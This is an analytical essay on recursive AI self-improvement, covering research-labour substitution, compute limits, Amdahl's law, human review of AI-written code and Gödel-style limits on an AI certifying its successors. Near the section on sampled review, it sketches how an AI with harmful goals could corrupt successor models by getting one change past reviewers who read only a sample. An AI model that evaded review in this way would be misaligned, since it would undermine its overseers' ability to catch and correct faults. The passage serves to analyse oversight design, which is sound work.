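- In computer vision, the median estimate was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4.
- It was 0.8 for computer chess and 1.1 for linear programming, a kind of mathematical optimisation.
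- It was 1.6 for the amount of data that AI needs to learn by trial and error.
- It was 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as Boolean satisfiability problems.

Eth and Davidson raise these figures to about 1 to 4 for AI software, because measures of efficiency miss new capabilities and improvements made after the main training run. They then reduce the range to about 0.5 to 2, because researchers in these fields also had increasing computing power, which may explain some of the progress. Each doubling takes twice as long as the last at r = 0.5 and 29 percent less time at r = 2, so the range includes both a slowdown and an explosion. They set the limits of this range largely by judgement.

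Records of human research can show how quickly ideas get harder to find, but not whether AI can replace the people who found them. If one essential task still needs people, progress might not accelerate even if r is well above 1.

### Computing power as the next limit

Even if AI replaces researchers perfectly, it still needs computing power to test its ideas. Let L be total research labour, H + M, and let E be the computing power available for experiments. If these combine in the same way as people and machines did in the ρ = −1 case, then:

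R = 2LE/(L + E)

With one unit of computing power (E = 1), one human researcher and AI equivalent to another 999 researchers, R is 1.998. Removing the person hardly changes R, while adding a second unit of computing power nearly doubles it. The ceiling is the same as before, but it now depends on computing power, and people barely affect it unless they are much better than the AI at choosing experiments.

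Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, which describes how easily one can replace the other. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They inferred σ from how companies respond to changes in relative prices. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of computing, and companies respond by using more than 10 percent more computing power per employee, then σ is above 1 and the two are good substitutes.

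Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of the model. When they measured computing power directly, they estimated σ at 2.58, which means that companies can easily replace computing power with labour. They then assumed that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the latest models, so experiments need more computing power as models grow. With this assumption, their estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra labour is useless without more experiments.

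The two results differ because computing got much cheaper compared with wages, while experiments at the scale of the latest models got more expensive. If σ is above 1, AI progress can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips as long as λ is greater than β. If σ is below 1, it accelerates only if β is negative, meaning ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then produce an intelligence explosion without help from AI.

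The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing at most of the companies, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, with 90 percent of research and development computing going to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't bias the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

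Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to find ways around a shortage of computing power, such as more efficient algorithms that let each experiment use less of it. Whitfill and Wu's second version is a reason to doubt this, because companies also use better algorithms to train more capable models. If experiments have to scale with those models, a company can't run more experiments than before.

Eth and Davidson also suggest learning more from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, extrapolating from small experiments removes the limit only if AI researchers keep getting better at it.

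Both papers assume that AI can fully replace human researchers. Whitfill and Wu add human and AI labour together in their model, and assume that AI did no research before 2025. Their σ measures how easily research labour and computing power can replace each other, so even a perfect estimate wouldn't show how easily AI can replace people.

### How to find out whether AI can replace researchers

The most direct test is to change the amounts of human and AI effort separately and measure how much research gets done. It works best when AI effort is already plentiful. At H = M = 1 with equal weights, doubling either kind of effort raises research by 50 percent if they are perfect substitutes and by 33 percent if ρ = −1. A noisy experiment could easily miss that difference. At H = 1 and M = 10, the results are much further apart:

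| ρ | Gain from doubling people | Gain from doubling AI effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 percent | 91 percent |
| 0 | 41 percent | 41 percent |
| −1 | 83 percent | 5 percent |

Cunningham and colleagues propose a similar experiment for labour and computing power, in which a company gives research teams random amounts of each. Since this would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. To test whether AI effort can replace human effort or needs it, a company could vary the number of researchers and the amount of AI work each team can use, while keeping the computing power for experiments fixed. Otherwise a shortage of experiments could make extra AI effort look useless even if AI can replace people.

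Company budgets offer indirect evidence. If AI work gets cheaper and the tasks it can do stay the same, AI's share of research spending rises when σ is above 1 and falls when σ is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. AI may be replacing people easily, or it may have taken over new tasks while people remain essential for the rest. The figure is a share of computing, not of the whole research budget, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much AI companies spend running AI for research.

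A short trial could make people seem harder to replace than they are. If half the researchers leave for a week, their unfinished work may pile up because nobody has had time to reorganise it, whereas over a year the company might train its AI to do much of that work. Repeating the trial with each new generation of models would help to show whether people are becoming easier or harder to replace. If doubling the number of researchers brings a bigger gain each time, people are becoming the scarce input, while a gain that shrinks towards zero would suggest that AI is replacing them, provided computing power isn't the limit.

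## Human steps that take a fixed amount of time

People can delay a round of improvement without doing much work, and the substitution function doesn't capture this. If a manager needs ten minutes to approve a training run but can't look at it until Friday, the run can't start until Friday. To find out how much such delays slow improvement, we have to measure elapsed time instead of effort.

### Amdahl's law

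In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up one part of a job saves at most the time that part used to take. If people account for a share q of the time in a round and everything else becomes s times faster, the whole round becomes faster by a factor of:

1/(q + (1 − q)/s)

Suppose a round takes ten weeks, with two weeks of human work and eight weeks of machine work, so q = 0.2. If the machine work becomes 100 times faster, it takes about 13 hours, and the whole round takes a little over two weeks, which is 4.8 times faster than before. Even infinitely fast machines would make the round only 5 times faster. With machine work 100 times faster, human work takes up 96 percent of the round, so halving the human time would make the round 9.3 times faster than it was originally.

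Amdahl's law assumes the amount of work in a round stays the same. A company could instead keep the ten-week round and have its machines do 100 times as much in their eight weeks. It would then get about 80 times as much done per week, if two weeks of human work were still enough to direct and check it all. The computer scientist John Gustafson made the same point about parallel computers in 1988.

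In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert applies Amdahl's law to a researcher who assigns work to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Going from no agents to three or four is a large gain. Some people can get more out of 30 or 40, but Lambert thinks few could come up with 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. He also expects the agents to duplicate each other's work, because similar models find similar solutions.

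*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes the stronger claim that new insights have to come one after another, so adding agents doesn't bring them sooner. Faster thinking does bring them sooner. An AI that thought 100 times as fast as a researcher could get through a year of such work in less than four days. People can't speed up their thinking like that, so their steps are the most likely to keep taking the same amount of time while the other steps get faster.

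### Adding a month to every round

In recursive self-improvement, the machines also get faster from one round to the next. Suppose each round doubles AI capability, and the machine work takes six months in the first round and then half as long as in the previous round. Without people, infinitely many rounds fit into 12 months, so growth is singular, meaning that capability becomes infinite in a finite time. The table shows what happens if every round also needs one month of human review.

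| Round | Capability afterwards | Machine time in this round (months) | Months so far, AI alone | Months so far, with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 11 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.5 | 10.5 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.375 | 11.6 | 16.6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.012 | 11.99 | 21.99 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.00001 | 12.00 | 32.00 |

With review, ten rounds take about 22 months. The first round takes seven months and later rounds approach one month, so growth speeds up sevenfold and then levels off at one doubling a month. By the tenth round, the machine work takes less than nine hours, and the AI is idle for about 99 percent of the round.

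The month of review might still be worthwhile if it makes each round more productive. Suppose a round without review produces a twofold gain. If the machine work takes six months, adding the review speeds up progress only if it raises the gain above about 2.24-fold. The gain has to exceed fourfold if the machine work takes one month, and about 2,000-fold if it takes three days. The same review can therefore speed up progress at first and slow it down later, as the machine work gets shorter, even if the quality of the review never changes.

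### Generation time

Ord calls the length of a round its generation time and shows that singular growth depends on how quickly it shrinks. If capability rises in rounds, it reaches infinity by a finite date only if two conditions both hold:

- The generation times of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to an infinite total.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the generation times add up to a finite total, infinitely many rounds happen within that time, and capability passes every limit as long as the gains don't shrink too fast.

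If rounds of improvement shorten too slowly, there is no singularity, however large the gains. Suppose the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The total time is infinite, so capability is finite at every date, even if each round multiplies capability A by 2^A. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, all the rounds together take about 101 years, and there is a singularity even if the nth round adds only 1/n to capability.

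A minimum generation time rules out singular growth, but growth can still be faster than exponential. For example, if capability starts at 2 and each one-month round squares it, it grows to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 in four months.

Growth that is faster than exponential but not singular is rare in equations where each improvement helps the research immediately. If dA/dt is proportional to a power of A, all growth faster than exponential is singular, meaning that capability becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord gives dA/dt = A ln A as an exception, in which capability grows as an exponential of an exponential. He argues that such growth becomes the normal case once improvements come in rounds that take time, because it only requires gains that rise faster than capability and a round length that can't shrink to zero.

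Such growth also makes a singularity hard to predict, because a rising growth rate doesn't prove that one is coming. An elasticity above 1, the usual sign of self-sustaining acceleration, doesn't prove it either if it is measured over a limited period. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

### What a fixed human step rules out

If every round of improvement has to wait a month for people, at most 12 rounds fit into a year. In Ord's model, this rules out only reaching infinite capability in a finite time, which was never realistic. Twelve monthly doublings would still multiply capability by 4,096 in a year. If each review took one day, ten doublings would require ten days of reviewing and multiply capability about a thousandfold. A single round could also bring a very large jump. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up, which leaves the shape of the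 curve unchanged, would produce a decade of progress each year.

Lambert expects progress to look more linear than exponential, and he gives human supervision as one reason. A human step that takes a fixed amount of time sets a minimum length for each round of improvement, but growth would still be exponential if each round multiplied capability by the same factor. It would be linear if each round added the same amount, so Lambert's forecast also depends on his other claim, that improvements get harder as models become more complex.

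Even the limit on the number of rounds depends on how the company organises the work:

- If people review one model while the AI builds the next, the two steps overlap. In the example above, the tenth review ends after about 18.5 months instead of 22, but growth still settles at one doubling a month.
- If people inspect the AI once a month while it carries on improving, the rounds no longer wait for them. Infinitely many rounds could then happen between two inspections.
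- If only some kinds of improvement need review, the others can run at machine speed. Ord gives examples of feedback loops that last decades, such as inventing a new way to make chips, and others that last seconds, such as rewriting the software around a model. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements if the model itself doesn't change, but that is his judgement and not part of the proof.

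Removing people wouldn't reduce the generation time to zero either. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that physical work such as making better chips can't go arbitrarily fast. If training a model takes at least a month however good the AI is, AI working alone is also limited to one round a month. Removing a one-month human review would then at most double the number of rounds.

### People inside the feedback loop

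Human steps can also affect how much of an improvement reaches the next model. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates this effect from the delay. He describes an AI company, including its researchers, with four quantities:

- The recursive gain, a, is how much a small rise in the AI's research ability would increase the productivity of later research if none of the benefit were lost.
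- Operational closure, χ, is the share of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system. It lies between 0 and 1.
- Frontier hardness, σ, is how quickly further progress gets harder as capability rises.
- The delay, τ, is the time before an improvement comes back as more productive research.

The first three determine whether improvements build on each other:

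R = χa/σ

A small improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle if R is above 1, and its effect fades if R is below 1.

Closure can be high even when many people are involved. Suppose two laboratories both have a = 3 and σ = 2. In the first, people check all the AI's work well enough that 90 percent of the benefit reaches the next model, so R is 1.35. The second has no human reviewers, but so much of the AI's work fails in testing that only 40 percent of the benefit reaches the next model. Its R is 0.6, so its improvements fade even though it is more autonomous.

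The delay doesn't affect R, but it limits how fast improvements can build on each other. The effect of a small improvement can grow by at most a factor of R per delay, however much research the company does. If the first laboratory has a six-month delay, the effect can grow by at most 35 percent every six months. If one of those months is human review, dropping the review would shorten the delay to five months. But if closure then fell from 0.9 to 0.6, R would fall to 0.9 and the amplification would stop.

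In Burtsev's model, hiring more researchers speeds up progress without changing R, because the model multiplies the basic rate of research by the AI's effect on it. The equation h + aI adds the work of people and AI instead, so extra people lower the measured strength of the feedback. Nobody has established which model is closer to the truth.

Nobody has measured the recursive gain, closure or hardness, so Burtsev tries a range of values with a delay of six months. Without feedback, capability takes 24 years to get halfway to the model's ceiling. With a gain of 0.5, it gets there about 2.7 years sooner, even though R never reaches 1. With a gain of 15, it takes 4.5 years. In every case R ends up below 1, because progress gets harder near the ceiling. These times aren't forecasts, and they depend heavily on the values chosen.

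Burtsev also points out that closure may fall as the AI produces more work, since human review and experiments can't always keep up.

### When AI writes more than people can review

Programmers already have this problem. They usually submit a change to a program as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before the change becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed.

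By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Some of this increase may not be due to AI. When He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they adopted AI, and adjusted for company-wide changes, they estimated that AI had raised output by a factor of 1.46. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the developers chose when to start using AI.

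The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but its number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. If every change had needed as much human attention as before, and reviewers had worked at the same pace, the company could have handled only about 1.5 times as many. It managed the rest by reducing human review:

- The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent.
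- The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent.
- The share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose only about 1.7-fold, close to the growth in reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Each person's capacity for careful review seems to have been nearly fixed, as Amdahl's law would require, but the company stopped insisting on careful human review for every change.

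Review still caused delays. AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to completion than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They may also have been harder in ways the data don't measure.

He and his colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes didn't need an unusual number of quick repairs. Perhaps much of the earlier human review had been unnecessary. But these measures miss faults that take months to appear and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain. And because the company makes business software, its experience shows how a review system behaves under pressure but not how much faster AI research would go with less review.

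### Reviewing with AI

AI can also help people review. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those who had used AI for reviewing, 78 percent thought it improved the quality of their reviews and 68 percent thought it made them faster.

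Yet developers who used AI for reviewing had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't, possibly because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. Overall, 56 percent said keeping up had become harder since AI began writing code, and 22 percent said it had become easier. Reviewers can fall behind even when AI speeds up their reviews, if the number of changes grows faster.

Forty-seven percent also said it had become more common for them to review less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19 percent said it had become less common. One developer described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken the way most people view their email. The team noticed only after accepting it. Because Newman and colleagues relied on developers' own accounts, and only about 9 percent of those invited took part, the survey can't establish how many faults reviewers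 missed.

AI can save human time by reviewing everything first. *the final bottleneck*, an essay by a software developer, recommends this as an alternative to limiting the number of changes that people can submit. Anthropic already uses an automated reviewer to look for bugs and security flaws in changes to its own code.

The reliability of this arrangement depends on whether AI and people miss different faults. Suppose each round of improvement contains one serious fault, and the AI reviewer catches 90 percent of such faults. The chance that it catches all ten faults in ten rounds is 35 percent. If people then independently catch 90 percent of the faults that the AI missed, the chance that every fault is caught rises to 90 percent. If they approve whatever the AI has passed, it stays at 35 percent, and the human step takes time without adding safety. An AI reviewer that resembles the AI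 author may also miss the same faults as the author, and so catch far fewer than 90 percent.

### Reviewing samples

People could also review a random sample of the changes. If they read a tenth of them, a month of review shrinks to three days, and the example with monthly doublings speeds up to about ten doublings a month. But if a fault occurs in only one change, the chance that someone reads that change is just 10 percent. If the same fault occurs in 20 changes, the chance that someone reads at least one of them rises to 88 percent.

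Human review can take the same amount of time however much the AI produces, if people check a random sample of fixed size. If they check 300 randomly chosen changes and find no faults, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of all changes are faulty, whether the AI has made 10,000 changes or a million. The number of faults can still grow, because 1 percent of a million changes is 10,000. And if reviewers recognise only half the faults they see, finding none in 300 changes lets them be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 2 percent are faulty.

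Whether reviewing one change in ten is good enough depends on how much damage one fault can do. In ordinary software, a company can often repair a fault once customers notice it. A fault in the code that trains or tests an AI could affect the next model, which then helps build its successor. Ord also raises the possibility of an AI with harmful goals deliberately corrupting all its successors. It might need to get only one change past the reviewers, and a one-in-ten sample would usually miss it.

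A company could therefore have people read every change to its training and testing code and only a sample of the rest. The developers Newman and colleagues interviewed likewise wanted to save human attention for the most important concerns. Reviewing changes this way would keep the human step short as long as there were few critical changes. If their number grew along with everything else, the company would again have to choose between waiting for people and accepting changes that nobody had read.

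## Whether people contribute something no program can compute

AI can shorten many of the human steps in a round of improvement. But if people do something that no program can do, at least one human step will always remain. People who believe this often call the human contribution "non-algorithmic", which can mean three different things:

- The contribution may be uncomputable, meaning that no program could produce it, however long it ran.
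- It may be new to the system, meaning that nobody could derive it from what the AI already contains. The result of an experiment that nobody has run yet is an example.
- It may be unwritten, meaning that nobody has set it down as a procedure. Experienced researchers can often spot a bad experiment without being able to explain how.

Machines can in principle contribute anything that people can, unless it is uncomputable. An AI that controls laboratory equipment can collect new results, and a neural network can learn an unwritten skill from examples. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose has done most to publicise the idea that people can do something no algorithm can. According to the London Review of Books' review of *Shadows of the Mind*, he uses "algorithm" for anything that a Turing machine, an idealised computer, can do, so his claim is about uncomputability.

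### Questions that no program can always answer

The best-known uncomputable task is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program eventually finishes or runs for ever. Suppose a program looks for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. The program tries every combination in turn and stops if it finds one that works. Anyone who could always tell whether a program finishes could have settled the theorem immediately, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it.

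Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program halts on a given input. Suppose a program called the checker could always do this correctly. A programmer could then write a second program, called Contrary, that takes the code of any program and uses the checker to determine whether that program halts when it receives its own code. Contrary runs for ever if the checker outputs "halts", and stops if the checker outputs "runs for ever". If Contrary receives its own code, the checker's output is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

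This limit applies only when one program must answer infinitely many questions. For any single program, either a program that always prints "halts" or one that always prints "runs for ever" gives the right answer, though it can be hard to know which.

The logician Kurt Gödel had found a related limit in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules so precise that a computer can check every proof. Any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved, a result known as Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. The halting problem gives a simple version of this result. Suppose a system proves only true statements, and proves "this program never halts" for every program that runs for ever. A computer could then solve the halting problem by running a program while searching for a proof that it never halts, because eventually either the program would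 halt or the search would find a proof. No computer can solve the halting problem, so a formal system that proves only true statements must leave some true statements of this kind unproved.

For each system S of this kind, Gödel constructed a sentence G that amounts to "S does not prove this sentence". If S is consistent, it can't prove G, so G is true. This argument can be carried out within S, so S proves "if S is consistent, then G". If S also proved its own consistency, it would prove G. A consistent system of this kind therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

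### Turing's attempt to get round Gödel

One remedy is to add the missing truths as axioms. In his 1938 doctoral dissertation, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (published in 1939), Turing examined what happens if someone keeps doing this. The logic L₁ is a starting logic L plus axioms stating that whatever L proves is true. L₁ proves L's Gödel sentence but has a Gödel sentence of its own, so L₂ adds the same kind of axioms about L₁, and so on. L_ω combines all these finite stages, and L_(ω+1) adds axioms about L_ω. The subscripts are ordinals, which continue counting past the finite numbers.

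Turing proved that every true statement of the form "all whole numbers have property P" has a proof by stage ω + 1. Fermat's Last Theorem can be written in this form. The result depends on a trick and does not contradict Gödel's theorem, although it seems to.

A computer can't list infinitely many stages at once, so it needs a notation for ω, which is a program that lists stages 0, 1, 2 and so on. For Fermat's theorem, Turing's method uses a rigged notation:

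- Before listing each stage, the program checks one more case of the theorem.
- If it never finds a counterexample, it lists all the ordinary stages and is a correct notation for ω.
- If it finds one, it refers back to itself instead. The logic built from it then has axioms vouching for its own proofs, which makes it inconsistent.

The starting logic can prove that a counterexample would make the rigged logic inconsistent. The next stage has an axiom stating that the rigged logic is consistent, so it can prove that there is no counterexample.

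But to trust this proof, a mathematician has to know that the notation is correct, and it is correct only if Fermat's theorem is true. Turing therefore described his completeness theorem as "of no value". He also showed that no program can always determine which ordinal a notation stands for. For any machine, he could construct a notation that stands for ω if the machine never prints a 0 and for the ordinal 0 if it does. A program that could always distinguish these cases could also determine whether any machine ever prints a 0, which is as impossible as solving the halting problem. The uncomputable step has moved from finding the proof to choosing the notation. Welch suggests in *Some Reflections on Alan Turing's Centenary* that Turing may have found these results somewhat disappointing.

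Turing divided mathematical reasoning into intuition and ingenuity. Intuition makes spontaneous judgements that don't come from conscious reasoning, such as recognising a correct notation. Ingenuity arranges the steps of a proof so that each one needs as little intuition as possible. Turing thought intuition was often right but not always. The biographical article *Alan Turing* points out that he didn't suggest what the brain was physically doing in a moment of intuition.

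Turing assumed an unlimited supply of ingenuity because a machine can replace ingenuity with a search through every possible proof. That assumption is reasonable for studying what a machine could ever prove, but not for estimating how fast research can go. Even with an alphabet of ten symbols, there are 10^1000 possible texts of 1,000 symbols. No computer could search that many, so an AI company can't rely on exhaustive search to replace ingenuity.

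### Lucas's argument

The philosopher J. R. Lucas made Gödel's theorem into an argument against the whole idea that minds are machines. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, reasons as follows:

1. A machine works by definite rules, so some formal system corresponds to everything it can produce as true.
2. If that system is consistent and includes arithmetic, it can't prove its Gödel sentence.
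3. A person can see that the Gödel sentence is true.
4. The person can therefore do something the machine can't, so the machine isn't a complete model of the person's mind.

Adding the Gödel sentence to the machine doesn't help, because the new machine has a Gödel sentence of its own. The same is true of adding a rule that supplies infinitely many of them. Lucas compares the argument to a game in which his opponent proposes a machine and he finds something it can't do. He only has to beat whichever machine his opponent claims is equivalent to Lucas's mind, not every machine at once.

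The weakness is in step 3. The Gödel sentence of an inconsistent system is false, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including that sentence. A person must therefore know that the system is consistent before she can see that the sentence is true. If the system is supposed to match her own mind, she must know that her own reasoning is consistent.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them, whereas a truly inconsistent machine would assert anything at all. He also argued that people have to assume they are consistent in order to think. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that having to assume something doesn't make it true. As an example of how long mathematicians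 can all be wrong, it cites Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, in which nobody found the error until 1890.

Putnam (1995), in a review of *Shadows of the Mind*, added that a program imitating real mathematicians would also have to be able to withdraw a proof it had accepted. Such programs exist, but Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to them, because it covers only systems that never withdraw a proof.

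In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised a different problem. To write a system's Gödel sentence, someone has to know in detail how the system works, and a system equivalent to a human mind might be too complicated for anyone to understand. Lucas's argument then shows only that either no formal system captures all of human arithmetic, or people can't understand the one that does. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help. They might help him write the sentence, but he would still need to know that the system was consistent.

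People have similar blind spots. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley proposed the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradicting themselves, but this doesn't mean their minds are fundamentally different from his.

Gödel himself concluded more cautiously, in a 1951 lecture, that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas believes that Gödel rejected the second possibility, but Gödel's theorem doesn't rule it out. If such problems exist, the human mind could be a machine that can't solve them.

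### Penrose's two arguments

Penrose's argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) was similar to Lucas's but used Turing's theorem. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he argued more carefully that no system that people can know to be sound (to prove only true statements) captures all of their mathematical reasoning. Putnam thinks this much follows from reasonable assumptions, and Chalmers also accepts it in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995). But a program could still do everything mathematicians do, as long as nobody could know it was sound.

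Penrose considers this implausible. He argues that the axioms of such a program would be obviously true and that mathematicians wouldn't rely on rules they found dubious. Putnam replies that a program as long as the New York telephone book might produce only correct proofs even though nobody understood it well enough to be sure. Chalmers argues that a simulation of a brain wouldn't consist of neat axioms and rules. A logician could always find an equivalent system that did, but its rules might be as complicated as the brain itself. These replies seem right, and they are easier to believe now that people use large neural networks every day without being able to follow how they work.

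The logician Solomon Feferman also reviewed the book, in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he pointed out technical mistakes in the book's treatment of Gödel's theorem, and Penrose replied the following year.

Penrose's second argument doesn't require anyone to work out whether a complicated program is sound. In Chalmers's simplified version, it goes roughly like this:

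1. Suppose a mathematician knows that the formal system F captures all of her reasoning.
2. She knows that her reasoning is sound, so F must be sound. The system F′, which is F plus the statement that F captures her reasoning, must also be sound.
3. She therefore knows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ can't prove that sentence.
5. But F′ now captures everything she can establish, so she both can and can't establish the sentence.

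Penrose concludes that no formal system captures the mathematician's reasoning. Strictly, the contradiction shows only that she can't know which system does. That would still be striking, because it would mean that she couldn't find out even from a complete study of her brain.

Chalmers thinks the real mistake is in step 2, where the mathematician claims to know that her own reasoning is sound. Using a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, he derives a contradiction from that claim without assuming that she is a machine. Let B(A) mean that she believes A with complete certainty. Suppose that she knows what she believes, that she can draw simple conclusions from it, and that she is certain she never believes a contradiction. Anyone who can do arithmetic can construct a sentence G for which:

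G is true if and only if B(G) is false

The contradiction then follows in four steps:

- If she believed G, she would know that she believed it. But G implies that she doesn't believe it, so she would believe a contradiction.
- She can work this out for herself. Since she is certain that she never believes a contradiction, she becomes certain that she doesn't believe G.
- That is exactly what G states, so she believes G.
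- By the first step, she now believes a contradiction.

So no consistent reasoner of this kind, human or program, can be completely certain of its own consistency. People may well be consistent, and a mathematician can be 99 percent sure that she is, but Lucas and Penrose's argument requires certainty. If people can only be highly confident that their own Gödel sentences are true, a program could be just as confident about its own.

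Chalmers's objection is the most damaging because it applies even if people are consistent and know exactly how their minds work. But it doesn't prove that a program can do everything people can. Nobody has shown whether people can compute something that no program can.

### Can an AI prove that its successor is safe?

Chalmers adapted his derivation from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that if a system S proves "if S proves P, then P is true", it also proves P. A consistent system S therefore can't prove that all its own proofs are reliable. If it could, it would prove "if S proves that 0 equals 1, then 0 equals 1", and by Löb's theorem it would then prove that 0 equals 1.

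This creates a problem for an AI that takes an action only if S proves the action safe. Suppose it is considering whether to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule. It can't examine all the successor's future actions in advance, so it has to prove in S that any action is safe if S proves it safe. By Löb's theorem, it can do this for a particular action only if S already proves that action safe. The AI therefore can't give general approval to a successor that relies on S. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) and explored several ways round it, but found no fully satisfactory solution.

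An AI can approve a successor that relies on a weaker system. In a slightly strengthened version of Turing's sequence, L₅ can prove that L₄ is reliable, and L₄ can prove the same of L₃. A series of AIs that started with L₅ would have to stop after five successors. But if the first AI used L_ω, it could approve a successor that used stage 1,000,000, which would leave room for a million more. The series still has to end, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. In practice, the main difficulty is that someone has to accept the strongest system at the start without a proof that it is reliable, rather than the limit on the number of generations.

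A person could judge that S is sound and add this as an axiom, which is what Turing thought intuition was for. But people can't prove that their own judgement is reliable either, and programmers could give the AI the same axiom from the start. The person contributes an assumption that might be wrong, and Löb's theorem still applies.

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the "Gödel machine", a design for a program that improves itself through proof. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and its goal. While one part of the program acts, another searches for proofs. The machine rewrites its code only if it finds a proof that making the change now will serve its goal better than continuing to search. It can even rewrite the part that searches for proofs.

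The guarantee depends on the axioms being correct, and the machine has to reject any useful change whose benefit it can't prove. To use this design for a modern language model, a company would need axioms that describe what makes an answer good and how billions of numbers in a neural network produce it, and nobody has written such axioms.

Companies test their models instead. Suppose the old model repairs 600 out of 1,000 faulty programs and the new one repairs 650 out of another 1,000. If the two were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent a company from concluding that the new model is better, because a test result isn't a proof. But the new model may still fail in situations that the test didn't cover.

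*From AGI to ASI* mentions hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that an AI produced in one batch, many of them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A correct proof in Lean belongs to a fixed formal system, so a long enough search would find it without any uncomputable intuition. The AI's achievement was to find the proofs in a reasonable time.

### An infallible oracle

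Suppose, however, that Lucas and Penrose are right, and people can answer questions that no program can. Turing imagined an "oracle" that always solves problems of a certain uncomputable kind. He said nothing about its nature except that it "cannot be a machine".

If an AI company employed an oracle for the halting problem, a woman who correctly answered one question a day about whether a program ever halts, no AI could take over her job completely. Even she couldn't answer everything, because Turing showed that machines with access to an oracle have an uncomputable problem of their own, which their oracle can't solve.

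She might not be much use in AI research, where few questions are uncomputable. The company can find out which of two training methods works better by trying both, and whether a program finishes within a month by running it for a month. These experiments may be expensive, but a machine can do them.

The oracle could save the company some of this expense. For example, someone could write a program that tries every training method up to a certain length and halts if one produces a model that passes a particular test. The oracle could say within a day whether such a method exists, while an ordinary computer might need longer than the age of the universe. But this search is finite, so a fast enough computer could compute the same answer, and her only advantage here is speed.

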